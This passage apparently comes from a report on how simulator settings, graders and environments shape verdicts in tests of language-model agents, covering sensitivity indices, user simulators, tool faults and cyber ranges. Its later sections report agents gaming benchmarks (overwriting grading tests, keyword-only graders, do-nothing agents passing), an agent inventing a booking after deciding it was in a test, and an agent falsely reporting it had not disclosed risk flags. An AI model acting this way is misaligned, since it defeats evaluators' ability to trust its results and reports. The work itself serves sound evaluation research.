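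Verdict indices become harder to interpret when nearly all simulators pass or nearly all fail. Il Idrissi and colleagues take an output that is the sum of three independent quantities, so the output itself has no interactions. The verdict still shows strong interactions when failure is very rare or almost certain, because crossing a distant limit usually takes several high values at once. As an extreme case, suppose an agent fails only when ten two-valued settings all take their worse value. Each setting then has a first-order index of about 0.1% and a total index of about 50%, so a tester who saw only the first-order indices would dismiss all ten.

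Rare failures are also expensive to sample. If 1% of simulators fail, 1,000 rows contain about ten fails, and each index depends on the few rows where a swap changes the verdict. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, say that the number of evaluations often becomes unaffordable. They describe a way to get first-order indices from the failing cases alone, using Bayes' rule:

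P(fail | *x_i*) = P(*x_i* | fail) · P(fail) / P(*x_i*)

In the example, the user is pushy in all the failing simulators but in only half of all simulators. The probability of a fail with a pushy user is therefore 1 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. Long tasks are equally common among the failing simulators and the rest, so they have no effect on their own. The tester can calculate this from the fails already collected while estimating *q*, so it needs no extra runs. The method works less well for total indices, because the tester then has to estimate how often whole combinations of the other settings occur among the fails. Ehre and colleagues note that this limits the approach to problems with few inputs.

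### Cheaper ways to find the important settings

Morris screening, which M. D. Morris published in 1991, is often the best place to start. It changes one setting at a time, but from several random starting points instead of one default. A pass through *d* settings takes *d* + 1 lists, and testers usually make between 5 and 15 passes. Ten passes through 10 settings take 110 lists, or 22,000 runs at 200 runs per list, which is less than 1% of the runs the two-matrix method needs.

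The tester records the average change caused by each setting and how much the change varies between starting points. In the example, long tasks always add three points. A pushy user adds five points from half the starting points and nothing from the others. That averages only 2.5 points, but the variation shows that its effect depends on another setting. Testers often ignore the signs of the changes when averaging, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. But then random errors in the measured rates don't cancel out either. At 200 runs for each list, a setting that did nothing would still show an average change of about 1.4 points.

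Morris screening can also use the verdict as its output. At the 5% limit, long tasks never change the verdict, while a pushy user changes it at half the starting points. Hefele notes that the method can rank settings without measuring how important each one is, which is enough to decide which to study further.

Another way to save runs is to fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's output from its settings. The tester runs the agent on perhaps a few hundred lists of settings, fits the surrogate to the results, and computes the indices from its predictions, which take almost no computing time. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes how to do this with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. Polynomial chaos expansion fits a polynomial instead, and the indices can be calculated directly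 from its coefficients. Hefele rejected this method for a model with more than 30 possible inputs because the work doubles with each added input.

A surrogate fitted directly to pass/fail results tends to smooth over the jump at the limit. Fitting it to the rate and then applying the limit to its predictions avoids this, but the predictions must be most accurate near the limit. Engineers therefore often choose new sample points near the limit as they refine the surrogate.

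If computing an index for each setting takes too much computation, the tester can group the settings and treat each group as a single setting. Sorting ten settings into three groups (the user, the tools and the tasks, for example) cuts the 12,000 lists to 5,000. In the eight-simulator example, the group containing A and B would have a verdict index of 1, but the tester wouldn't know how to divide it between them.

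Some settings are choices rather than quantities, such as which model plays the user. The variance formulas work for these too, because they only compare averages and don't need the options to have an order. A factorial design, which tries every combination, often suits them and can need fewer runs than random sampling. Ten two-valued settings have 1,024 combinations, less than a tenth of the 12,000 lists in the two-matrix method, and trying them all leaves chance variation as the only source of error. With *N* = 1,000, the full design is smaller for up to 13 two-valued settings.

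*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) uses a full factorial design with six factors, including the agent, its reasoning effort and the amount of training data it sees, and runs each of the 144 combinations once. It analyses each agent separately because a given effort level doesn't mean the same thing for different agents. The same problem could arise with user simulators, if one model told to be "impatient" becomes curt and another becomes abusive. A single run per combination can't separate chance from the highest-order interaction, so a safety test would need repeats.

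### Settings that depend on each other

Everything so far assumes that the settings are independent. If tool faults are more common during long tasks, for example, the parts of the variance no longer add up to the total, so Sobol indices can't be read as shares. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend Shapley effects instead, which are based on a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. A setting's Shapley effect is the additional share of the variance explained by learning that setting, averaged over every order in which the settings could be learned. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1, even when the settings depend on each other.

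When the settings are independent, the rule divides each interaction equally among the settings involved. In the example, A and B get half each and C gets nothing. Now suppose that pushy users always bring long tasks and polite users always bring short ones, so that C is a copy of A. The simulator is unchanged, and task length still has no influence on the verdict, but the Shapley effects become 2/9 for A, 5/9 for B and 2/9 for C. C gets a share because you can now tell from the task length whether the user is pushy.

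That may help someone deciding what to measure, since task length is easier to look up than pushiness, but it would mislead someone deciding what to fix. Ehre and colleagues instead compute two versions of each index, one with and one without what a setting contributes through its links with the other settings.

Shapley effects also take a lot of computation to estimate. The basic sampling method that Il Idrissi and colleagues describe takes *N* + *d*!(*d* − 1)*N_v N_p* evaluations, where *d* is the number of settings and *N_v* and *N_p* are the sizes of two inner samples. For ten settings, *d*!(*d* − 1) is already about 33 million. Sampling only some of the orders of the settings makes the number of evaluations manageable but loses some precision. A third method reuses a single existing sample and finds similar cases within it.

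### A driver model with 28 parameters

Hefele's master's thesis, written with BMW, applies the method to a large simulator. Carmakers test automated driving in simulated traffic, so they need simulated human drivers. BMW's driver model has settings such as desired speed, reaction time and how far ahead the driver looks. Hefele treated the model as a black box and analysed 28 of its settings. The output was the car's speed at a chosen moment, not a pass or fail, so these are ordinary Sobol indices rather than verdict indices.

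The first scenario was a check on the method. On an empty road with no speed limit, the driver's desired speed had an index of about 1 and nothing else mattered, as expected. Adding a speed limit of 100 km/h made the driver's willingness to exceed the limit matter too. Its first-order index was about 0.17 and its total index about 0.27. The total was higher because the effect of this setting depends on desired speed, since a willingness to speed makes no difference to someone who wants to drive at 90 km/h.

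Interactions were much stronger in emergency braking, where the driver comes upon a stationary car. Seventeen seconds into the simulation, reaction time had a first-order index of almost zero but a total index between 0.45 and 0.65. An engineer who looked only at first-order indices would have ignored reaction time. The indices also depended on the moment chosen. Two seconds earlier, before most drivers had begun to brake, desired speed explained nearly all the variance.

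Hefele dealt with chance by fixing the random seed, computing a full set of indices, and repeating this for 20 or 40 seeds. This is harder with language models, because changing one setting alters the wording of an early message, and the rest of the conversation can then go in a different direction even with the same seed.

Hefele counted 287,840 simulations for the speed-limit analysis of all 28 parameters. The thesis gives the number of lists as *d*(*N* + 2), but the standard formula is *N*(*d* + 2), which would give 307,200. Hefele then dropped the parameters that didn't matter and repeated the analysis with four parameters and twice as many samples. Testers of agents could avoid many runs by working in the same two stages. A simulation of the driver model takes between a few seconds and three minutes, so it is not always much faster than an agent's run.

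### What the indices depend on and what they miss

Sobol indices depend on both the simulator and the ranges and weights the tester chose. If the tester in the eight-simulator example thinks a pushy user is 90% likely instead of 50%, the first-order verdict index falls from 0.33 to 0.09 for the pushy user and rises from 0.33 to 0.82 for tool faults, even though the agent and the simulator haven't changed.

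Hefele ran into this problem when the simulated driver approached a slower car. The range for how far ahead a driver could see began at zero seconds, so some drivers were effectively blind and crashed. The indices then varied widely from seed to seed, and even with four times as many samples, the confidence intervals were more than ten times too wide. With a range of 10 to 20 seconds, the indices were stable and the setting had no influence. Hefele reasonably calls the first range unrealistic. But in a safety test, narrowing a range until the crashes disappear could remove the cases the test is meant to find, so the tester should justify each range before seeing the results.

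*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) checks the assumed weights directly by shifting the distribution of one input and calculating how much the probability of failure changes. The tester only has to reweight the existing runs. Raising the probability of a pushy user from 50% to 70% increases the share of failing simulators from 25% to 35%, while changing the probability of long tasks leaves it at 25%. The sign of the change also shows which direction is dangerous. Sobol indices don't show direction, so a tester who uses them still has to look at the failing cases to see which values they share.

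The indices are shares of the variance, so they also don't show how large that variance is. A setting could explain 90% of the variance in a rate that only ranges from 1.8% to 2.2%. If every simulator returns the same verdict, the verdict's variance is zero and its indices are undefined. Like *q*, the indices can't reveal a discrepancy shared by every available simulator, such as excessive patience in all the user simulators.

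### Language-model agents

No published study appears to have computed Sobol indices for the simulator settings in a test of a language-model agent, for the rate or for the verdict. The method is familiar to people who simulate older agents that follow written rules. *SSRCA* (2025), for example, compares its own way of analysing such models with total indices. The nearest case with a language model is *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025). It computes first-order and total indices for a model choosing among ten reasoning strategies over five steps, but the uncertain input is the reward used in training, not a simulated user or tool.

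*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) divides the variance of scores given by language models acting as judges. The choice of judge explains 8.7% of the variance, the way of prompting the judge explains 1.2%, and the interaction between them explains 5.6%. If these are the only two settings, prompting has a first-order Sobol index of 0.012 and a total index of 0.068, so its effect on its own is less than a fifth of its total effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) divides the variance of agent leaderboards in a similar way.

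Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed one component at a time in simulations where language models interact. In a repeated game, they reworded the description of a player's character without changing the strategy it described. The largest change in cooperation was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The effect of the wording depended on the model, which is an interaction, and a tester who tried only DeepSeek would have concluded that the wording mattered little. The study reports differences between pairs of conditions, so it doesn't show how the components it varied would combine.

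Cost is one likely reason for the gap. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) varied the prompts in a simulated epidemic, which it calls a first step, and warns that this kind of analysis can become prohibitively expensive compared with traditional models. But a useful first study of an agent's verdict could use 16,000 runs instead of 2.4 million. Five two-valued settings make 32 simulators, and running each one 500 times would give every first-order and total index for both the rate and the verdict, with some error from chance in simulators close to the limit.

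## Experiments that change the simulator and keep the agent

Several research groups have already changed one part of a simulator while keeping the agent, or at least the model behind it, the same. Their experiments are simpler than the factorial design suggested above, and most measure task success rather than safety. They still show how much a change to the simulator can affect an agent's score.

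### Seven simulated customers and one agent

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) paired one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with seven user simulators. Only the language model playing the customer changed. The agent faced 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 in telecoms, 50 for an airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. The table shows the agent's mean reward, which is the share of tasks it completed, averaged over the four kinds of task. The last column shows how often the simulated customer followed all of its instructions.

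| Model playing the customer | Agent's mean reward | Conversations with no breach by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

If the agent needed a mean reward of 75% to pass, it would pass with three of the simulators and fail with four. At 70%, it would fail only with GPT-5.4-mini. At 60% or 80%, the choice of simulator would not change the result.

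The spread also depends on the task. The agent's scores range from 41.2% to 45.8% in banking, but from 58.8% to 88.6% in retail. With GPT-5.4-mini as the customer, the agent gets its lowest retail score and one of its highest banking scores. If we treat the published rates as a small factorial design, the choice of customer explains 6% of the variance in scores by itself and 13% when interactions are included (first-order and total Sobol indices of 0.06 and 0.13), although chance could account for up to half of the interaction.

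### How much of the spread could be chance

Each simulator went through each task only once, so some of the 15.2-point spread in mean reward must be luck. For a rough upper estimate of how much, we can treat every run as an independent draw with the average success rate for its kind of task. Each mean reward then has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If there were no real differences between the seven simulators, their means would span about 6 points on average, and more than 9 points one time in 20. Chance alone therefore can't explain the 15.2-point spread, and by this estimate it accounts for at most about a sixth of the variance among the seven means.

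The estimate overstates the variation due to chance, because every simulator was used on the same tasks, and the agent probably solves some of them nearly every time and others almost never. In banking, the same calculation predicts a range of about 14 points from chance alone, but the actual range is 4.6 points.

However, much of the spread comes from one simulator, GPT-5.4-mini. The other six cover 7.6 points, and by the same calculation, chance alone would produce a range at least that wide about one time in ten. These six probably differ, because the calculation overstates the effect of chance, but their exact order isn't reliable without repeated runs. *Lost in Simulation*, described in a later section, found a spread of about nine points between user models.

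Repeating the runs looks affordable. By Jain and Sandhu's figures, simulating the customer in all seven sets of conversations cost roughly $120, not counting the agent. They also suggest testing a second agent next, because it might cope better or worse with the same customers.

### Breaches that the score misses

Each simulated customer receives private instructions about who they are, what they know and what they want. Standing rules also require them to reveal information only when the agent asks and to invent nothing. To check whether the customers obeyed, Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 write four to eight criteria for each task. A different model reviewed the criteria, and Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. The customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded.

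The most common breach was giving information too early, with 480 cases. One telecoms customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent asked for them. Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 4.3 percentage points, though the rate rose in more than half of the comparisons. Customers strayed from their goal less often, in 134 cases, but this lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

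Early disclosure reduces the work the agent has to do. In successful conversations, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked slightly fewer questions when the customer disclosed information too early, yet it received the same reward. This matters for a safety test that limits, for example, how often an agent changes an account without first asking who is calling. If the customer volunteers a name and number, the agent has no opportunity to make that mistake. The test could then clear an unsafe agent, and the error would not show up in the task score.

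The 24.4% figure is uncertain because Opus both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and only one person checked a sample of its work. In telecoms, the team could also check mechanically whether customers had carried out required actions on their simulated phones. Customers had failed to do so in 54 conversations, but Opus had marked every criterion as met in 23 of those, so the true share of breaches may be higher. Breaking an instruction also doesn't necessarily make a simulated customer less realistic. Plenty of real callers begin with their name and number, so a simulated customer who breaks the rule by doing this may be more realistic than one who follows it.

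### Planting defects in user simulators

A tester could try to avoid bad user simulators by scoring their quality first. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such scores work. They took records of real people working with agents to make things such as apps, games and designs, and had a simulated user replay each session with a new agent. They then planted a defect in the simulated user, replayed the session with the same agent, and checked whether the quality scores fell.

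The team planted ten defects in simulated users. Some users pursued a different goal, forgot requirements or stopped early. Others approved broken work, switched language or favoured one agent by excusing its mistakes. The team then tested three existing sets of quality measures. The sets adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten defects, and the set adapted from VISTA detected five. These counts are generous, because a set got credit if any one of its measures fell reliably.

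All three sets missed the favouritism. This is the most worrying result for anyone comparing agents, because favouritism raises the favoured agent's score and rank even though the user's goal, requirements and writing style stay the same. The sets' combined scores were also higher for users told to approve broken work than for normal users. Even VISTA's best measure for this defect scored a group of these approving users higher than normal users about 99% of the time.

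Simulated users can be too easily satisfied even without a planted defect. In one replay, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, while another delivered only text prompts for making the images in a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou and colleagues also built their own set of measures, which detected all ten defects. They designed it in response to the gaps they had found, so a perfect score on the same ten defects is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be. It also has weak spots:

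- **Stopping early:** The measures that compare groups of simulated users with groups of real ones missed this defect. The normal simulated users talked for longer than real people do, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic. A measure applied to individual conversations did detect it, but preferred the sound version only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
- **Approving broken work:** The group measures separated sound groups from defective ones perfectly when every user had the defect. When half or fewer had it, they did no better than guessing.
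- **Filtering single conversations:** The best measure could keep out 95% of the conversations with defects only by also discarding about 90% of the sound ones.

The team then applied their measures to six user simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall score but was not the best at ranking agents. Of the 36 possible pairs among nine agents, it ordered 26 the same way as the reference ranking from real users, while SimulatorArena's simulator matched the reference on 30. The reference may be wrong in places because it depends on a language model's reading of how satisfied the real users were.

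### Disturbing the tools

Agents also depend on their tools, which are usually more reliable in a test than in use. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models. They started with 199 short tasks in which a model has to choose the right tool and call it correctly, then disturbed the tasks in 22 ways, one at a time. They based each disturbance on a reported software fault or an earlier study.

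| What they disturbed | Example | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The user's request contains typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | A wrong tool has the same name as the right one | 10–20 points |
| Tool metadata | Names or descriptions mislead about speed or cost | About 40 points |
| Tool responses | The first call returns a fault, such as a timeout | About 30 points |

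The effect in the first row is too small to distinguish from zero for any single model, because 199 tasks leave an uncertainty of about seven points. The effects in the last two rows are far larger than that. Larger models didn't reliably do better. LoopTool, a family of models trained to use tools, lost 43 points from misleading metadata at 8 billion parameters and 51 points at 32 billion.

These falls in accuracy show what happens when a disturbance occurs, but a tester also needs to know how often it occurs. The fault tests made the first call fail every time. If 2% of calls failed in real use, a 30-point fall on those calls would lower overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. But disturbing one thing at a time can't reveal the effects of combinations, like the pushy user and faulty tools in the earlier example.

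The results don't transfer directly to safety or to the best current agents. Nearly all the models were small open ones, and the only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long surpassed. Models also got no credit for stopping after a fault, which is often the right thing to do in a safety test.

### Imitation company networks

Some settings stay fixed because changing them would require building something new. For example, most cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks for testing whether an agent can carry out an attack, have no defenders.

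The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used such a range to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

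The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where the attacker already has access to the network. It said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This is a good way to word a result when a test uses only one value of an important setting, because it states the tested conditions and doesn't generalize beyond them.

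Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but they are a poor estimate of how often it does, since they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result also depends on the computing budget and the information the agent starts with. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rises steadily each time the budget is multiplied, with no plateau. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.5 more concrete hints, and its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on one group of tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on another.

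*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added the missing defenders, which were also language-model agents. They secured the machines and responded to the intruder during the attack. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, so the results don't show how Mythos Preview would have done.

On a network of 6 machines with no defenders, the attacker reached all 6 targets within an hour. With a defender on one machine it reached 4, and with every machine defended it reached none. On a network of 30 machines, it reached 20 of 30 targets without defenders, between 18 and 21 with one machine defended, and none with all of them defended. But the defenders of the larger network stopped it by making every server unreachable, so the zero partly reflects an outage that would have cut a real company off from its own servers.

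The team also tested the defender on two more realistic networks, counting the machines the attacker took over. On the first, which imitated a company, the attacker took over 11 machines in about 4 hours without a defender and 6 in about 12 hours with one. But it had also taken over only 6 in an earlier undefended session, in which some machines crashed. On the second network, which imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over 16 machines without a defender and none with one. However, the undefended attack ran for about 48 hours over five sessions, while the defended attack lasted less than 7 hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted about 4 hours, the attacker took over only 3 machines.

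The defenders had advantages too, since on these two networks they started 30 minutes before the attacker and knew the whole layout. The results also depended on how good the defender was. When a smaller model defended the company network, the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defence. Each defended result comes from a single session. The experiments make it likely that good defenders would greatly reduce an attacker's success, but they give only a rough idea of how much.

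### Dividing the variance of leaderboards

The nearest existing relative of a full sensitivity analysis is *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which an earlier section mentioned briefly. It analyses nearly 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks and asks how far the ranking of models depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that manages its memory, offers it tools and turns its output into actions. For a single benchmark, it defines the reliability of a ranking of models as

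reliability = *σ²_M* / (*σ²_M* + *σ²_IM*/*n_i* + *σ²_MA*/*n_a* + *σ²_e*/(*n_i n_a*))

Here *σ²_M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *σ²_IM* comes from some models being better at particular tasks, and *σ²_MA* from some models suiting particular scaffolds. *σ²_e* is the remaining variance, including chance. There are *n_i* tasks and *n_a* scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains *n_i* but does not change *σ²_MA*/*n_a*. If the models' fit with their scaffolds varies as much as the models themselves, and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed two-thirds. In the nine benchmarks the paper analyses most closely, even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.10. For one web-browsing test, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helps much more, raising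 the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The scaffold is part of the agent if the developer will release it with the model, and part of the test otherwise. Rankings of model-scaffold pairs have a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone. If customers will connect a model to their own scaffolds, a verdict on that model would have to allow for the variation between scaffolds.

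*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the ranking of two old models reversed. In the original published results for τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o completed 61.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0%. With a common scaffold and test environment, GPT-4o completed 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55.7%. The original scores were not rerun for this comparison, so other differences may have contributed.

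The leaderboard analysis concerns the order of the models, so its formula leaves out the effect of a scaffold that lowers every model's score by the same amount. A sensitivity analysis of a verdict has to include that effect, because the verdict compares scores with a fixed limit and the same loss could turn several passes into fails. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that scores are substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so a leaderboard with a trustworthy order may still be a poor basis for a pass or fail.

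The data are also limited because each of the nine benchmarks has results from only two or three scaffolds. For the web-browsing test, the estimated agreement between scaffolds is 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577. The analysis also doesn't separate out settings such as the model playing the user or the tools' fault rate, and researchers would need to vary these deliberately to measure their effects.

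### Which simulator to believe

Experiments of this kind can show that a verdict depends on a simulator setting, but they can't identify the right value for that setting. Suppose again that the customer-service agent needs a mean reward of 75% to pass. It passes with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the simulated customer and fails with Gemma-31B, even though these two followed their instructions more faithfully than the other simulated customers did.

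Taking a majority vote among the simulators doesn't help either. The agent fails with four of the seven, but Jain and Sandhu picked them to compare products, not to represent the public. Adding two simulators with which the agent passes would reverse the majority. The seven scores don't rule out that the agent might complete 60% of the tasks with real customers, or 85%, and only data from real customers can determine the actual rate.

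Some simulators can be ruled out with less work. In one telecoms conversation, Gemma-26B, playing the customer, told the agent that it was switching off its phone's airplane mode but never did. The conversation was scored as a success, but anyone who compared the log with the state of the phone could see that the simulated customer had failed.

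## Inspections of simulators and graders for faults

Comparing a conversation log with the state of a simulated phone is a simple form of verification. Verification needs no data from real customers and often no new runs of the agent, but it has to cover the grader as well as the simulator.

### What inspectors look for

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grader should record a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into a checklist, adds a section on reporting, and applies the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven broke the first condition, seven broke the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

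Reading the code is enough to find some faults. SWE-Lancer, a test of programming ability, kept its grading tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. An agent didn't need the password to replace those tests with one that always passes, and could then score 100% without solving anything. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, one kind of attack sends a database a SLEEP command to make it pause. The grader only checked the database's log for the word SLEEP, so agents got credit for commands that never ran, which overstated their success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

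Another check is to run an agent that does nothing. Some customers in τ-bench make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader records a success if the database is unchanged. An agent that sent only empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In a safety test, an agent that does nothing would have an unsafe-action rate of zero and pass whatever limit was set on that rate. A low rate is therefore good evidence of safety only if the agent also did the work that gave it a chance to cause harm.

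Inspectors can also give the grader answers they know are wrong, and read transcripts for failures the agent didn't cause. In OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because real websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. When a test measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking, this kind of fault makes the agent look safer than it is.

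Developers still use the checklist on their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific results, applies it to its own benchmark and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. But a self-assessment depends on the developers noticing their own mistakes.

### A judge that scored form over content

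Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found serious faults in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent must collect trade records from an imitation data service that returns them one page at a time. The service sometimes fails, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. The agent should retry failed requests, clean up the data and submit it with a short description and a log of its work. On the published leaderboard, two leading agents, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5 out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8.

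One reason was that the scaffold did the hard parts, including the retries, the cleaning and the submission. When the team ran seven models through it on one task, all seven submitted identical data. The other reason was that the judge, a fixed program, never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It checked, for example, whether the number of records matched the number in the agent's own description.

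The team showed this by giving the judge prepared submissions. Correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did invented records with a consistent description. Correct records scored 0.398 lower when the description contradicted them. An empty file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648.

Repairing either fault alone would not have been enough. With the original scaffold, the seven models tied even when the team scored them against the true records. When the models had to do the work themselves but the old judge scored it, Llama-3.3-70B got 0.523 for submissions without a single correct record. With both faults repaired, the average F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong records, ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, on five tasks with ten runs each. A zero doesn't mean that a model understood nothing, since Llama fetched most of the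 records but then submitted an empty file.

The judge had also distorted the result of one of the team's experiments. The team had registered a prediction that steadily worsening faults would hurt agents more than constant faults with the same average severity. The judge's scores for GPT-5 showed a difference of 0.011 in the predicted direction, but the difference disappeared when the team scored the same runs against the true records.

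The team then tested τ-bench's grader with prepared answers. It gave full marks to a successful transcript and zero to copies with a corrupted database entry or a wrong answer, so it passed this inspection. Yet on the airline tasks, the same grader gives a score of 38% to an agent that does nothing. A grader can reject every bad answer an inspector prepares and still accept one the inspector didn't think of.

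### Nine participants check their own tests

In 2025, testers from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise to find out what goes wrong when they test agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

The first part of UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with imitation tools. People and two other language models judged the transcripts. Depending on the language, one model judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, averaging about 23%, and the other on 23% to 41%, averaging about 28%. The model judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. In one task, a model judge did not flag a request to move money out of stolen accounts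 as malicious. In another, a model judge noted that the agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

If all the disagreements went the same way, an average disagreement rate of 23% would move the measured pass rate by 23 points. Disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the pass rate, but the verdicts on those runs would still be wrong. The human labels weren't perfect either. Annotators differed on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some chose pass or fail where others marked a task as impossible to assess.

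The pass rates also reflected both safety and ability. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. The two agents had average pass rates of about 46% and 23%, but they didn't necessarily act dangerously in every run they failed.

For the hacking part, the testers searched transcripts from a benchmark of 79 tasks for signs of faults in the environment, such as "Service unavailable" or "Timeout". Each of two agents had attempted every task ten times. The search found such signs in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, which both agents failed all ten times, the virtual machine couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another, 4 of 10 attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

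The 13% and 40% figures are rough, because a keyword search misses faults that produce other messages and doesn't show whether a fault caused the failure. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have found ways around the faults. UK AISI advises testers to check that success is possible on every task, and to consider excluding tasks where agents repeatedly run into such faults. Repairing and rerunning a task is better where possible, because excluding tasks that agents failed raises the success rate and may remove some that were simply hard.

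### Singapore and Korea run the same scenarios twice

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a more detailed exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. Each institute designed six scenarios, such as handling a refund or writing a public help page, and both ran all twelve in test environments they had built separately. Each institute ran three agents ten times per scenario, for a total of 720 runs. One language model played the user and, with different instructions, also judged the runs. People reviewed a tenth of them.

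In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began acting as the assistant. After one agent had scheduled a meeting and emailed the notes, the user offered to do the same job and asked where the notes were. Most of these conversations recovered within a few turns, apparently without affecting the scores. The simulated user did more damage when it invented facts. When an agent said it couldn't find any details of a flight booking, the user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the agent carried on as if they were real.

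Some agents acted as if they were in a demonstration. This was rare and happened only in the flight-booking scenario. When the booking site wouldn't open, one agent reasoned that it was in a test environment, made up a reservation and set about adding the flights to the calendar. A grader that checked only the calendar could have recorded a success. (A later section covers evaluation awareness.)

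Reading the whole transcript also shows when an agent misreports what it did. In the refund scenario, an agent told a customer about the internal risk flags on their account, then reported that it had not revealed them. The judge could catch such cases because it saw the messages and tool calls as well as the agent's final report.

The judge agreed with people on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round in which the judge and people disagreed on 18% of the safety criteria at both institutes. By June, this had dropped to 0.5% in Singapore and 4.7% in Korea. The institutes had refined their tests in between, but some of the agents and scenarios had also changed, so the refinements may not explain the whole drop. In both rounds, the institutes favoured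 narrow, factual criteria, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained anything sensitive.

Agreement on individual criteria can make a judge look more reliable than it is. A run counts as fully safe only if it meets every safety criterion, so one mistake by the judge can change the result. In Singapore's sample, the judge and people disagreed on at least one criterion in 8.3% of the runs.

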